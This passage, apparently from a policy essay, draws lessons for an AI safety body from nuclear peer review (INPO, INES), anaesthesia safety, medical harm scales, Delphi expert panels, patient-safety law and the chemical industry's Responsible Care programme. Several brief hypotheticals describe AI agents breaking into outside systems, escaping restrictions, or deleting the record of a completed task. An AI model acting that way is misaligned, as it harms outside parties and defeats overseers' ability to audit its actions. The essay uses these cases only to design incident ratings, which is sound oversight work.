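In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said that nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He asked that every board member receive the letter and that the company give copies to its insurer, the plant's other owners, and the head of the NRC. Both executives left their posts in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989.

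This pressure might have worked sooner. Pate's chronology records no contact with the board until August 1987, five months after the shutdown and more than two and a half years after the first warning. Until then, INPO had mostly taken its complaints to the people they were about. INPO could have had a rule that sent any grade of 5 straight to the board and the regulator and required the company to reply to both within 60 days. An AI safety body could adopt the same rule, although members might then dispute their grades more.

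### Davis-Besse: a danger that inspectors missed

INPO recognised that Peach Bottom was a bad plant but could not get it to change. It also failed at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where it overlooked the danger. In March 2002 workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole about the size of a football. Leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten through roughly six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the hot, high-pressure water.

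The corrosion had gone on for years. INPO's teams had visited during that time and the NRC had inspectors at the plant, but neither recognised the problem. There were clues, such as deposits of boric acid on the lid and rust that kept clogging filters, but the plant's staff had come to treat them as a maintenance nuisance. In 2001 the NRC asked plants like this one to check for cracks by the end of the year, but it then let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002.

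Peer reviewers know what to look for because they run similar plants, but they may also be so used to the same warning signs that they overlook them. INPO responded to this problem by putting more emphasis on safety culture, and in 2004 it published principles for judging it. AI companies that inspected each other could share blind spots in the same way. One remedy is to include a few experts from outside the industry on each inspection team.

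### Whether INPO made plants safer

Plants ran better after INPO's founding. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that plants had fewer unexpected shutdowns and spent more time at full power. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, credits INPO with today's high levels of safety and told Camacho that its process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

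But unexpected shutdowns are a better measure of reliability than of safety. A plant can avoid a shutdown by running with a fault that needs fixing, as Davis-Besse did. Preventing shutdowns also saves money. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so companies might have reduced shutdowns without INPO's help.

The lack of a serious US accident since 1979 is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. A hundred reactors running for 40 years would then have 0.4 accidents on average, and the chance of having none would be about 67%. If the yearly risk were five times as high, the chance of having none would still be about 14%.

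INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the regulator's. The NRC tightened its own oversight after Three Mile Island, at about the same time as INPO started work. Every US company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with the members. The two organisations also affect each other's work. In 1982, for example, the NRC cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar.

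My best reading of this evidence would be too generous if it ignored the insurers, who also had money at stake.

INPO probably helped, since it spotted the decline at Peach Bottom more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, but nobody knows how much of the improvement it caused.

New reactor companies may soon allow a comparison between INPO members and non-members. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a US government programme for new reactor designs has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit fully to a framework built around large reactors. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, which Nieh has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That argument doesn't apply to companies that stay outside INPO, and an accident at one of them could damage all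 the others.

### How the event scale works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, brought experts together in 1990 to design INES. The agencies wanted the public to understand the severity of a nuclear event as easily as the magnitude of an earthquake. Almost 80 countries have since appointed officers to apply the scale, according to the European Nuclear Society.

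The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) defines seven levels, plus a Level 0 for events with no safety significance. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | One member of the public gets more than the legal annual dose |
| 2 | Incident | A radiotherapy beam hits an electrician working above the ceiling |
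| 3 | Serious incident | A lost radiation source severely burns a worker's hand |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One person dies from radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | A waste tank explodes and contaminates a large area |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |

Raters judge an event by three criteria and use whichever gives the highest level:

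- *People and the environment* covers the radiation doses people received and the amount of radioactive material that escaped. It can justify any level up to 7.
- *Barriers and controls* covers damage inside a major facility, such as a melted core, even if nothing gets out. It goes no higher than Level 5.
- *Defence in depth* covers failures of the protections that are meant to prevent an accident, even if no harm follows. It goes no higher than Level 3.

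One of the manual's examples shows how the criteria combine. Two people took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine for scrap and broke open its radioactive source. Neighbours handled the glowing fragments, and four people died. The release was too small to rate Level 4, but a single death from radiation is enough for that rating, and the manual adds a level when there are several. The accident rates Level 5, the same as Three Mile Island, where a reactor core melted.

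The manual rates large releases by how much material escaped, not by the doses people received. Otherwise, a quick evacuation could lower the doses and make a severe accident look minor.

The defence-in-depth criterion resembles aviation's Event Risk Classification. For many facilities, raters consider what would have happened if every protection had failed, then count the independent protections that remained. They can add a level for problems such as a poor safety culture. But the aviation method can score a near miss higher than an accident that hurt someone. INES never rates a near miss above Level 3, so the hole at Davis-Besse could not have rated as high as an accident that killed one worker.

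The cap makes sense for informing the public, who mainly want to know whether anyone is in danger, but it would be a poor way to decide what to fix first. An AI safety body that copied it would also put most of its cases in the bottom three levels, because the alignment problems found so far have mostly been near misses.

### How Fukushima reached Level 7

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors overheated. Japan's nuclear safety agency, NISA, first rated the accident Level 4. On 18 March it rated each of the three reactors separately at Level 5 and a loss of cooling at a fourth unit at Level 3, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011). On 12 April NISA replaced the three Level 5 ratings with a single Level 7.

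The new rating depended on how much radioactive material had escaped into the air. Some materials do more harm than others, so raters convert the amount of each into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. The unit is the terabecquerel (TBq), a trillion radioactive decays per second. One TBq of caesium-137 counts as 40 TBq of iodine-131, partly because caesium-137 stays radioactive for decades and iodine-131 for only weeks. The manual suggests starting Level 5 at about 500 TBq, Level 6 at about 5,000 and Level 7 at about 50,000.

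NISA and a separate government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, each made an estimate. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a statement from Japan's industry ministry, compares them with Chernobyl:

| Estimate | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Caesium × 40 | Total in iodine equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA | 130,000 | 6,100 | 244,000 | about 370,000 |
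| Nuclear Safety Commission | 150,000 | 12,000 | 480,000 | 630,000 |
| Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,200,000 |

NISA based its total on an analysis of the damaged reactors, while the Commission worked backwards from radiation measured in the environment. The Commission's total was 70% higher, but both were far above 50,000 TBq, so the disagreement did not affect the rating. Wide levels are useful because experts can agree on a level without agreeing on a number, unless their numbers fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

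The top level has no upper limit, however, so Fukushima got the same rating as Chernobyl even though it released only about a tenth as much radioactivity. If the tenfold steps continued, Level 8 would begin at 500,000 TBq. Chernobyl would be Level 8, and the two Japanese estimates would fall on different levels.

The jump from 5 to 7 reflected new data about what had escaped in the first days of the crisis, as KUNC's *Fukushima vs Chernobyl still not equal* (2011) explained. Many people probably misread it as a sign that the plant was getting worse.

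The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) drew lessons from this. In the first days, raters knew that cooling had failed, which justified Level 3. They did not know whether the cores had melted, which could raise the rating to Level 5, or how much radioactive material had escaped, which could raise it to Level 7. The guidance suggests rating such an event "at least Level 3", and "at least Level 5" once it is clear that a core has melted.

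An AI safety body could report early ratings in the same way. After an agent breaks into an outside system, the developer might know within a day that a safeguard failed but need weeks to find out what the agent copied. If the body published a rating of "at least level 2", other companies would know to check their own agents and would not assume that the investigation was over. Hazard levels for AI would still be hard to draft, because raters need something to measure and deception has no unit equivalent to the terabecquerel.

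### Who decides the level

The country where an event happens rates it. Taking part is voluntary, though the IAEA encourages countries to report events at Level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible. An international advisory committee looks for places where the guidance needs to be clearer, but it does not issue its own ratings or overrule a country's.

A government may want to keep a rating low to calm the public or protect its nuclear industry. NISA, for example, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power in Japan. In mid-March, France's nuclear regulator was already describing Fukushima as a Level 6 accident, while the official rating was still 4. This does not prove that politics kept the rating down. The plant's instruments had lost power, NISA had little reliable data, and the Japanese authorities themselves eventually raised the rating to the maximum.

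Under the IAEA's manual, countries have to rate events by written criteria and explain the rating on the form they submit, so officers in other countries can follow the reasoning. If the facts are unclear, a country should give a provisional rating, then publish a final one and explain any difference. The IAEA's later guidance adds that the affected country is best placed to judge, and advises other countries against "second guessing" it.

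The affected country usually knows most in the first few days, but this matters less a month later, when other countries can measure the radiation that has reached them and make their own estimates. It also does not justify letting that country's government decide the final rating alone.

INES protects its ratings from pressure mainly by limiting what depends on them. The IAEA says that nobody should use ratings to decide whether to evacuate people or to compare the safety of companies or countries. Japan used the doses people might receive as the basis for extending its evacuation plans, the day before NISA announced Level 7. The IAEA warns that when companies treat ratings as a measure of performance, they have more reason to argue for a lower one. Some spend a long time disputing whether an event is Level 0 or Level 1, although to the public both levels mean that the event hardly matters.

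INPO's grades have real consequences, but outsiders assign them. An AI safety body could combine the two approaches. The affected company would publish a provisional severity range within a day, and people from outside the company would set the final level before it triggered any obligations.

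## Medicine: harm categories and structured expert panels

People who rate medical errors sort them into harm categories or ask a panel of experts to judge, because they usually have nothing to measure comparable to the radiation released in a nuclear accident. Medicine also has a long-running joint safety body, which American anaesthetists set up in 1985 with their equipment makers and insurers.

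### How insurance costs brought anaesthetists together

In the mid-1980s James Holzer, who worked on preventing losses at the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals, implored the hospitals' heads of anaesthesia to bring down the rising cost of malpractice claims, according to a first-hand account in PSQH's *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*. The same problem worried insurers across the country. Cooper and Pierce (1986), in *Safety Foundation Organized*, wrote that several thousand Americans a year died or suffered serious injury at least partly because of anaesthesia, and that known methods could prevent more than half of these cases.

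Cooper and Pierce were announcing the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). Its 30-member board included anaesthetists, nurses and representatives of drug and equipment makers, insurers, hospitals and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices. According to APSF, the founders made it independent so that it could discuss accidents openly. Its money came from the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) and several companies, though. The Foundation funds research and publishes a newsletter, but it cannot punish anyone.

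Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's board, a mixed board could include both a ventilator maker and an insurer. The maker might play down a fault in its machine, but the insurer would have a reason to object because it has been paying for the injuries.

Insurers also had information that no single hospital had. In 1984 the ASA began collecting closed claims, which are malpractice claims that have been dropped, settled or decided in court. Insurers opened their files to volunteer anaesthetists, who filled in a standard summary of each case. By 2001 the collection held 5,480 claims (Posner, 2001, *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*).

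In the 1970s, 36% of claims followed breathing problems, such as those caused by putting a tube into the patient's gullet instead of the windpipe. According to an analysis of 1,175 claims, deaths and injuries could be expected to be prevented by using a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, together with a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. By the 1990s, breathing problems accounted for 14% of claims, and the share of claims involving death or brain damage had fallen from 56% to 32%.

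These are shares of claims, so they do not measure how many patients died per operation. Many injured patients never claim, and insurers often close minor claims without a full investigation. Injuries also took five years, on average, to enter the database. With the same delay, an AI safety body would be studying models that were no longer in use.

Harvard's anaesthetists acted before the national results were available. A committee studied their past claims and concluded that closer monitoring would have helped, so the nine Harvard hospitals adopted compulsory minimum standards in mid-1985. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the expected resistance did not appear. The ASA's national standards, issued in 1986, require a qualified person to stay in the room throughout and to keep checking the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation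 and temperature.

No US regulation made the ASA's standards compulsory, but virtually all American anaesthetists came to follow them, probably in part to save money. By 1990 some insurers were agreeing to charge less to anaesthetists who followed the standards, according to *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990).

### How far deaths fell

*To Err Is Human*, an influential 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, presented anaesthesia as a model for the rest of medicine. It reported that deaths fell from 2 per 10,000 anaesthetics in the 1980s to about 1 per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s, at least a fortyfold drop.

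Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reviewed studies published since 1966 and found too little evidence for such a decline in deaths from anaesthesia. Some studies counted every death to which anaesthesia contributed, while others counted only deaths that it caused alone. The lowest rate, about 1 in 200,000, came from a study that counted only fairly healthy patients who died during the operation solely because of anaesthesia. Comparing an early study that used the broader definition with a later one that used the narrower definition will show a large fall even if the true death rate has not changed.

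Lagasse also had colleagues review every death within two days of a procedure at two hospital networks in the 1990s. They judged that an anaesthetist's error had contributed to 14 deaths in about 184,000 anaesthetics, or 1 in 13,000. Only three of the 14 led to legal action, so most would not have appeared in an insurer's files.

Ten years later, Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries*, combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics and kept the two kinds of death apart. In richer countries, the deaths per million anaesthetics were:

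| Period | Anaesthesia the only cause | Anaesthesia a contributing cause |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 684 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 32 | 234 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 25 | 85 |

Nearly all of the fall in deaths in the middle column came too early for the Foundation or the monitoring standards to explain much of it. Better training and drugs are likelier causes. The safety movement could explain more of the fall in the right-hand column, where deaths to which anaesthesia contributed dropped by almost two-thirds after the 1980s, even though patients were getting sicker. But surgery and intensive care were also improving at the time.

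Direct tests of monitoring have been inconclusive. Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, describe a count of major accidents at Harvard's hospitals from 1976 to 1988. Anaesthesia alone caused 11 accidents in about a million operations, and only one came after the hospitals adopted their monitoring standards. The difference was not statistically significant. If a quarter of the operations took place after the change and the standards had no effect, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing one accident or none in that period.

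A randomised trial of pulse oximeters with 20,802 patients found no difference in deaths or complications. But at the rates in the table, anaesthesia alone would kill fewer than one of 20,802 patients, so the trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent such deaths. Staff using oximeters did notice low oxygen more often. An AI safety body that wants to prevent rare catastrophes will also have too few cases to show whether its remedies prevent them, and may have to judge the remedies by whether they detect more near misses.

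### Grading an error by what happened to the patient

Hospitals often grade medication errors with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body that saw the need for a common scale in 1996. The index has nine categories, from A (something that could cause an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a death).

Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 units of insulin and a nurse gives 50 by mistake. An hour later the patient is shaky and confused. Staff give her glucose, and she recovers and goes home that afternoon as planned. The NCC MERP flowchart places the error with seven questions:

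1. Did an error actually occur? Yes. If the nurse had only noticed that two syringes looked alike, it would be category A.
2. Did it reach the patient? Yes. If a colleague had stopped the injection, it would be B.
3. Did it contribute to the patient's death? No. Otherwise it would be I.
4. Was the patient harmed? Yes. An unharmed patient would make it D if she had needed extra monitoring or treatment to prevent harm, and C if she had not.
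5. Did she need treatment to keep her alive, such as resuscitation? No. Otherwise it would be H.
6. Was the harm permanent? No. Otherwise it would be G.
7. Did the error put her in hospital or keep her there longer? No, so it is category E. If it had, it would be F.

Unlike aviation's Event Risk Classification, the index grades only the outcome, so the same syringe error could be graded anywhere from B to I. Its order also contains a value judgement that some patients would reject, since it treats being resuscitated and recovering fully (H) as more serious than going permanently deaf (G). The colours were also confusing until NCC MERP (2022) changed the category for deaths from green to red.

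*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) tested the index on 101 people from organisations that used a medication-error database. Each rated the same 27 written cases. Some had only the index, while others also had a paper or computerised flowchart. Overall kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, with an uncertainty interval from 0.41 to 0.81. The flowcharts made no difference, but merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74.

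That is good agreement for nine categories, though it may overstate how reliable the index is in practice. The researchers had written to 550 people, and those who took part were probably more interested in classification than most. The written cases also included all the facts, whereas staff who report a real error may not know yet whether the patient will recover. In another test, described in *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and colleagues asked nurses at a cancer centre to score ten cases on a different harm scale, and their scores were inconsistent.

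Training seems to help more than flowcharts. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of prescribing errors in children, pharmacists rated the same records and met to discuss their differences. Their lowest kappa on severity was 0.76 before the main work and 1.0 a year later. However, the researchers treated the most experienced pharmacist's ratings as correct, so the others may partly have learned to predict that pharmacist's ratings.

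In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, the pharmacist who found a problem graded it, and then a second pharmacist did the same. The two discussed any difference and brought in a third if they could not agree. An AI safety body could use the same procedure for routine cases, with the second rater coming from a different company.

### Rating a near miss by its worst case

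The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, wanted its staff to learn from errors that hurt nobody. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix* combines how bad an event is with how often such events happen:

| How often | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: several times a year | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
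| Occasional: several times in one to two years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon: sometime in two to five years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote: sometime in five to 30 years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If an event has injured a patient, raters judge severity by the patient's actual condition. If it is a near miss, which the VA calls a close call, they use the most likely worst case. For example, a surgeon is about to cut into a patient's left knee when a nurse points out that the operation should be on the right knee. The patient is unharmed, but the VA lists surgery on the wrong body part as catastrophic, so the event scores 3 no matter how rare it is.

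A score of 3 generally requires a root cause analysis, in which a team works out why the event happened. The team then writes an action plan with measures that show whether the remedies worked. The hospital would have to do this in the knee case even though the patient had the right operation and went home with no complaint.

Scores in the matrix depend very little on likelihood. A catastrophic event always scores 3 and a minor one always scores 1. For the two levels between them, the score changes only if the event is frequent. This suits hospitals, where staff may have to guess how often something happens, and it would suit AI companies even better. Two companies could disagree about whether an agent will escape its restrictions once a year or once in 20 years and give it the same score.

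Members would still have to agree on the worst case, which is as hard here as under the aviation method. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, guidance from a Massachusetts state agency, specifies only that the worst case be "reasonable".

If raters looked only at the actual harm once a patient had been hurt, the matrix could also rate that error as less serious than a near miss. A wrong drug that caused a rash might score 1, while the same drug would score 3 if a nurse had caught it in time. Rating both actual and potential harm avoids this, and *The Veterans Affairs root cause analysis system in action* (2002) describes VA safety managers as considering both.

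### How a panel turns nine opinions into one rating

Experts sometimes have to judge a danger for which there are few cases to count. If they meet in a room to discuss it, junior people may defer to senior ones and a confident speaker can sway the group. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid these problems.

In a Delphi study, experts answer a question separately. A coordinator then sends everyone the middle answer, the spread and usually the reasons people gave, without names. The experts reconsider and answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. In an early RAND study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360.

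The anonymity would also let an engineer at an AI company rate a fault in her own employer's model as severe without her employer or its rivals knowing which answer was hers.

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) later developed a version for medicine in which the experts meet. A panel, typically of nine, first reads a summary of the research. Members then privately rate how appropriate a treatment is for a particular kind of patient, from 1 (the harms clearly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits clearly outweigh the harms). At the meeting, members see their own ratings beside the others' anonymous ones. A moderator leads a discussion, and members then rate the treatment again in private, without having to reach a consensus.

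The same procedure could rate severity, with 1 for trivial and 9 for catastrophic. Suppose an AI agent finished a permitted task and then deleted the record of what it had done:

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Second rating | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Under the RAND/UCLA method, a nine-member panel disagrees if at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9. In the first round, three ratings are in the low range and four are in the high range, so the panel disagrees. The median, or middle rating, is 6, which is misleading because only one person chose it.

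At the meeting, the panel learns that A, B and C had assumed the company kept another copy of the record. The company confirms that it did not, and all three raise their ratings. Now only one rating is between 1 and 3, the median is 7, and the panel can call the fault severe. Under a stricter test, a panel agrees only if no more than two ratings lie outside the third of the scale that contains the median. This panel neither agrees nor disagrees under that test, because three ratings are still below 7.

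When members of a medical panel disagree, the panel classifies the treatment as uncertain, whatever the median rating. If a nine-member AI safety panel used this rule, three members from one company could make any fault "uncertain" by rating it between 1 and 3, even if the other six all rated it 9. Two members could not do this, so an AI safety body should limit each company to two seats or keep employees of the affected company off the panel.

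### Whether panels find the truth or only agree

Different panels can reach different answers from the same evidence. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998, Paul Shekelle and colleagues had three nine-member panels rate the same cases for heart surgery and related procedures, and three more do the same for hysterectomy. The panels agreed about 95% of the time on which heart procedures were inappropriate. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.52 because inappropriate cases were rare. When the researchers applied the panels' criteria to real patients, about twice as many procedures were inappropriate under one panel's criteria as under another's.

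A panel's ratings also depend on who sits on it. RAND researchers have found that doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors do. They may understand its benefits better, but they also earn money from it. AI developers who rate their own kind of product would likewise have both relevant knowledge and a financial interest.

Agreement within a panel is weaker evidence than it appears, because people move towards what they are told the group thinks, even when that report is false. In a Delphi study published in 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant asked people to rate goals for a school of education and deliberately reported a false group rating for one item, and participants shifted their ratings towards it. Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review of Delphi research concluded that consensus came mainly from pressure to conform, not from sharing information.

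A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright was more favourable to Delphi. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. Both reviews could be right, because a panel can become both more accurate and more conformist, for example if the people who know least are the quickest to change their answers. But many of the experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they are a doubtful guide to how experts would judge a new danger.

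Better evidence comes from comparing a panel's ratings with patients' later health. In 2001 Harry Hemingway and colleagues reported on 1,353 heart patients in London for whom bypass surgery was appropriate according to a nine-member panel's ratings. About a quarter received only drugs, and they were four times as likely to die or have a heart attack as those who had the surgery. Patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, so some of those on drugs may have been sicker to begin with. Even so, the panel probably identified people who needed surgery.

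An AI safety body could test its panels in a similar way by having them rate past incidents using only the information available on the first day, with the names and outcomes removed. The ratings of members who consistently missed the cases that later turned out badly would deserve less weight. The body should also publish the first-round ratings alside the final ones, so readers can see how much of the agreement came after members learned what the others thought.

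### A legal shield for safety reports

Hospital staff may hesitate to write down what went wrong if a patient's lawyer can read it out in court. Aviation dealt with a similar fear through confidential reporting. For medicine, Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005, which gives legal protection to error reports that hospitals send to *patient safety organisations*, outside bodies that collect and analyse them.

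A hospital that joins such an organisation sends it accounts of errors and near misses, along with the staff's analysis of the causes. The organisation compares them with reports from other hospitals and sends back advice. For example, if one hospital reports that two drugs with similar labels were mixed up, the organisation can check whether others have had the same problem and warn all its members.

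The law makes this material confidential and privileged, so courts generally cannot order a hospital to hand it over or allow it as evidence in a malpractice case. A narrow exception applies to criminal cases. The protection does not cover the patient's medical records or other documents the hospital keeps for separate reasons. A patient's lawyer can therefore find out that a nurse gave 50 units of insulin, but cannot read the hospital's analysis of why.

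In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department reported that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent further events. This was the hospitals' own opinion, and the secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to check.

Patients bear much of the harm from this secrecy. Someone whose mother died after an error may never learn that the hospital had analysed three similar errors the year before, and people choosing a hospital cannot compare the protected reports. Hospitals also have a reason to claim protection for as many records as possible. State courts have set some limits. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law did not protect incident reports that the state required hospitals to keep. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court upheld patients' right under the state constitution to see records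 of harmful incidents, even though a hospital had placed the records in its protected system.

A law for AI could make the same distinction. It could protect a company's candid analysis of why its agent broke into an outside system, along with the opinions of experts from other companies who helped with the analysis. The agent's logs would stay open to regulators and courts, so the victims could still prove what happened to them.

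## Chemicals: what a voluntary programme without sanctions achieved

INPO's effect is hard to measure because every US nuclear company belongs to it. The chemical industry is a better test. From 1988 to 2005, its main US trade association ran a safety programme, Responsible Care, without compulsory outside inspection. Most chemical companies never joined, and the government collected pollution figures from both members and non-members, so researchers could compare the two.

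### From Bhopal to a shared promise

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Industry polls also showed that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so even a company with a spotless record could do little alone to protect its reputation.

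The idea for a shared programme came from Canada, where the industry had published a statement of safety commitments ten months before Bhopal. When the Canadian association later made the commitments compulsory, 96% of its members had already signed, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care Canada*.

The board of the US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, unanimously approved Responsible Care in September 1988. The association's Public Perception Committee had proposed the programme, and the board gave it $250,000 and three staff for the rest of the financial year. The minutes (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1988) also record a discussion about cutting toxic releases, in which the chairman concluded that the association should avoid industry-wide percentage targets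 and emphasise local and company goals. The lack of such targets made it harder to show later that the industry had fallen short.

In October 1988 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association voted to make participation in the programme a condition of membership, according to the association's *1990-1991 Directory*. They agreed to ten principles and promised "good-faith efforts" to carry out codes of practice. The programme eventually had six codes, with more than 100 practices, covering emergencies, pollution, plant safety, transport, workers' health and the safe use of products.

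The codes described what companies should do, but not the results they should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

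### Why the association did not inspect or expel members

A trade association depends on its members' fees. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, explains that a company under pressure to improve could leave the association and still benefit from much of its lobbying. The board that would have had to punish members was made up of executives from member companies. Antitrust law, which also worries AI companies, often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

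At first, only a consultant knew how individual members were doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to carry out all the practices, and started giving the names of slow companies to one of its committees, which urged those companies to do more. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and send everyone the list. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it had never expelled anyone, though some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure.

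Members could also volunteer for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, and about half had done so by July 2000. The team checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

One promise, to tell the public about safety policies, was easy for outsiders to check. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group phoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions. Only 58% of the plants responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

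### Why a weak company may gain most from joining

Suppose outsiders would give a careful company 8 out of 10 for safety and a careless one 2. If both join the programme and outsiders see only its logo, they may give both companies the average, 5. The careless company then gains three points without spending anything, and the careful one loses three. A group that cannot keep out poor performers therefore attracts them, which economists call adverse selection.

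Once a company has joined, it also has little reason to improve. Suppose there are ten members, and cleaning up a plant costs its owner $5 million but improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $1 million to each member. If all ten clean up, each spends $5 million and gains $10 million, for a profit of $5 million. But a company that does nothing while the other nine clean up gains $9 million for free. If every company reasons this way, none of them cleans up, and they all miss out on the $5 million profit.

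A fine of more than $4 million would make cleaning up the better choice if inspectors caught every offender. If they caught only half, the fine would have to exceed $8 million, and without inspection no fine would be large enough.

Membership can also help a company defend itself after an accident, because the company can cite it as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Careless companies are more likely to need that defence.

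Good companies may still join, because some have a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. In the example, a company that gained $6 million from its own clean-up would clean up whatever the others did. King and Lenox count large, well-known firms such as DuPont among these companies. Weak companies may also have an honest reason to join, since they have the most to learn from the others.

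King and Lenox found that members in 1990 were larger and better known than non-members and polluted more than expected for their size and line of business. This fits the argument but does not prove it, because most of these companies had joined the association before Responsible Care existed and the programme was later made a condition of membership. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

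### Whether members cut pollution faster

Since 1987, US law has required larger factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used these reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so the researchers weighted each by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, the main ingredient of many hand sanitisers. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

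Members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but only about a tenth of the typical variation in a company's yearly improvement. It was no longer significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies. But that test was weak because few companies joined or left the programme during the period.

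King and Lenox also compared the years before and after 1990. In their main company-level model, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. They mention that the programme may have led outsiders to put more pressure on companies that had not joined. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution among non-members, which made membership look ineffective by comparison. Their dates may also blur the comparison slightly, since they treat 1989 as a year before the programme, although members had adopted it in October 1988.

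The industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period, so members were reducing theirs too. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The emissions data have weaknesses too. Companies report their own releases, and members may have reported more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The researchers also had to estimate plants' past size partly from the yearly changes in output that companies reported. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger write in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output fell by 20% should enter 0.8 but might enter 8 or 80.

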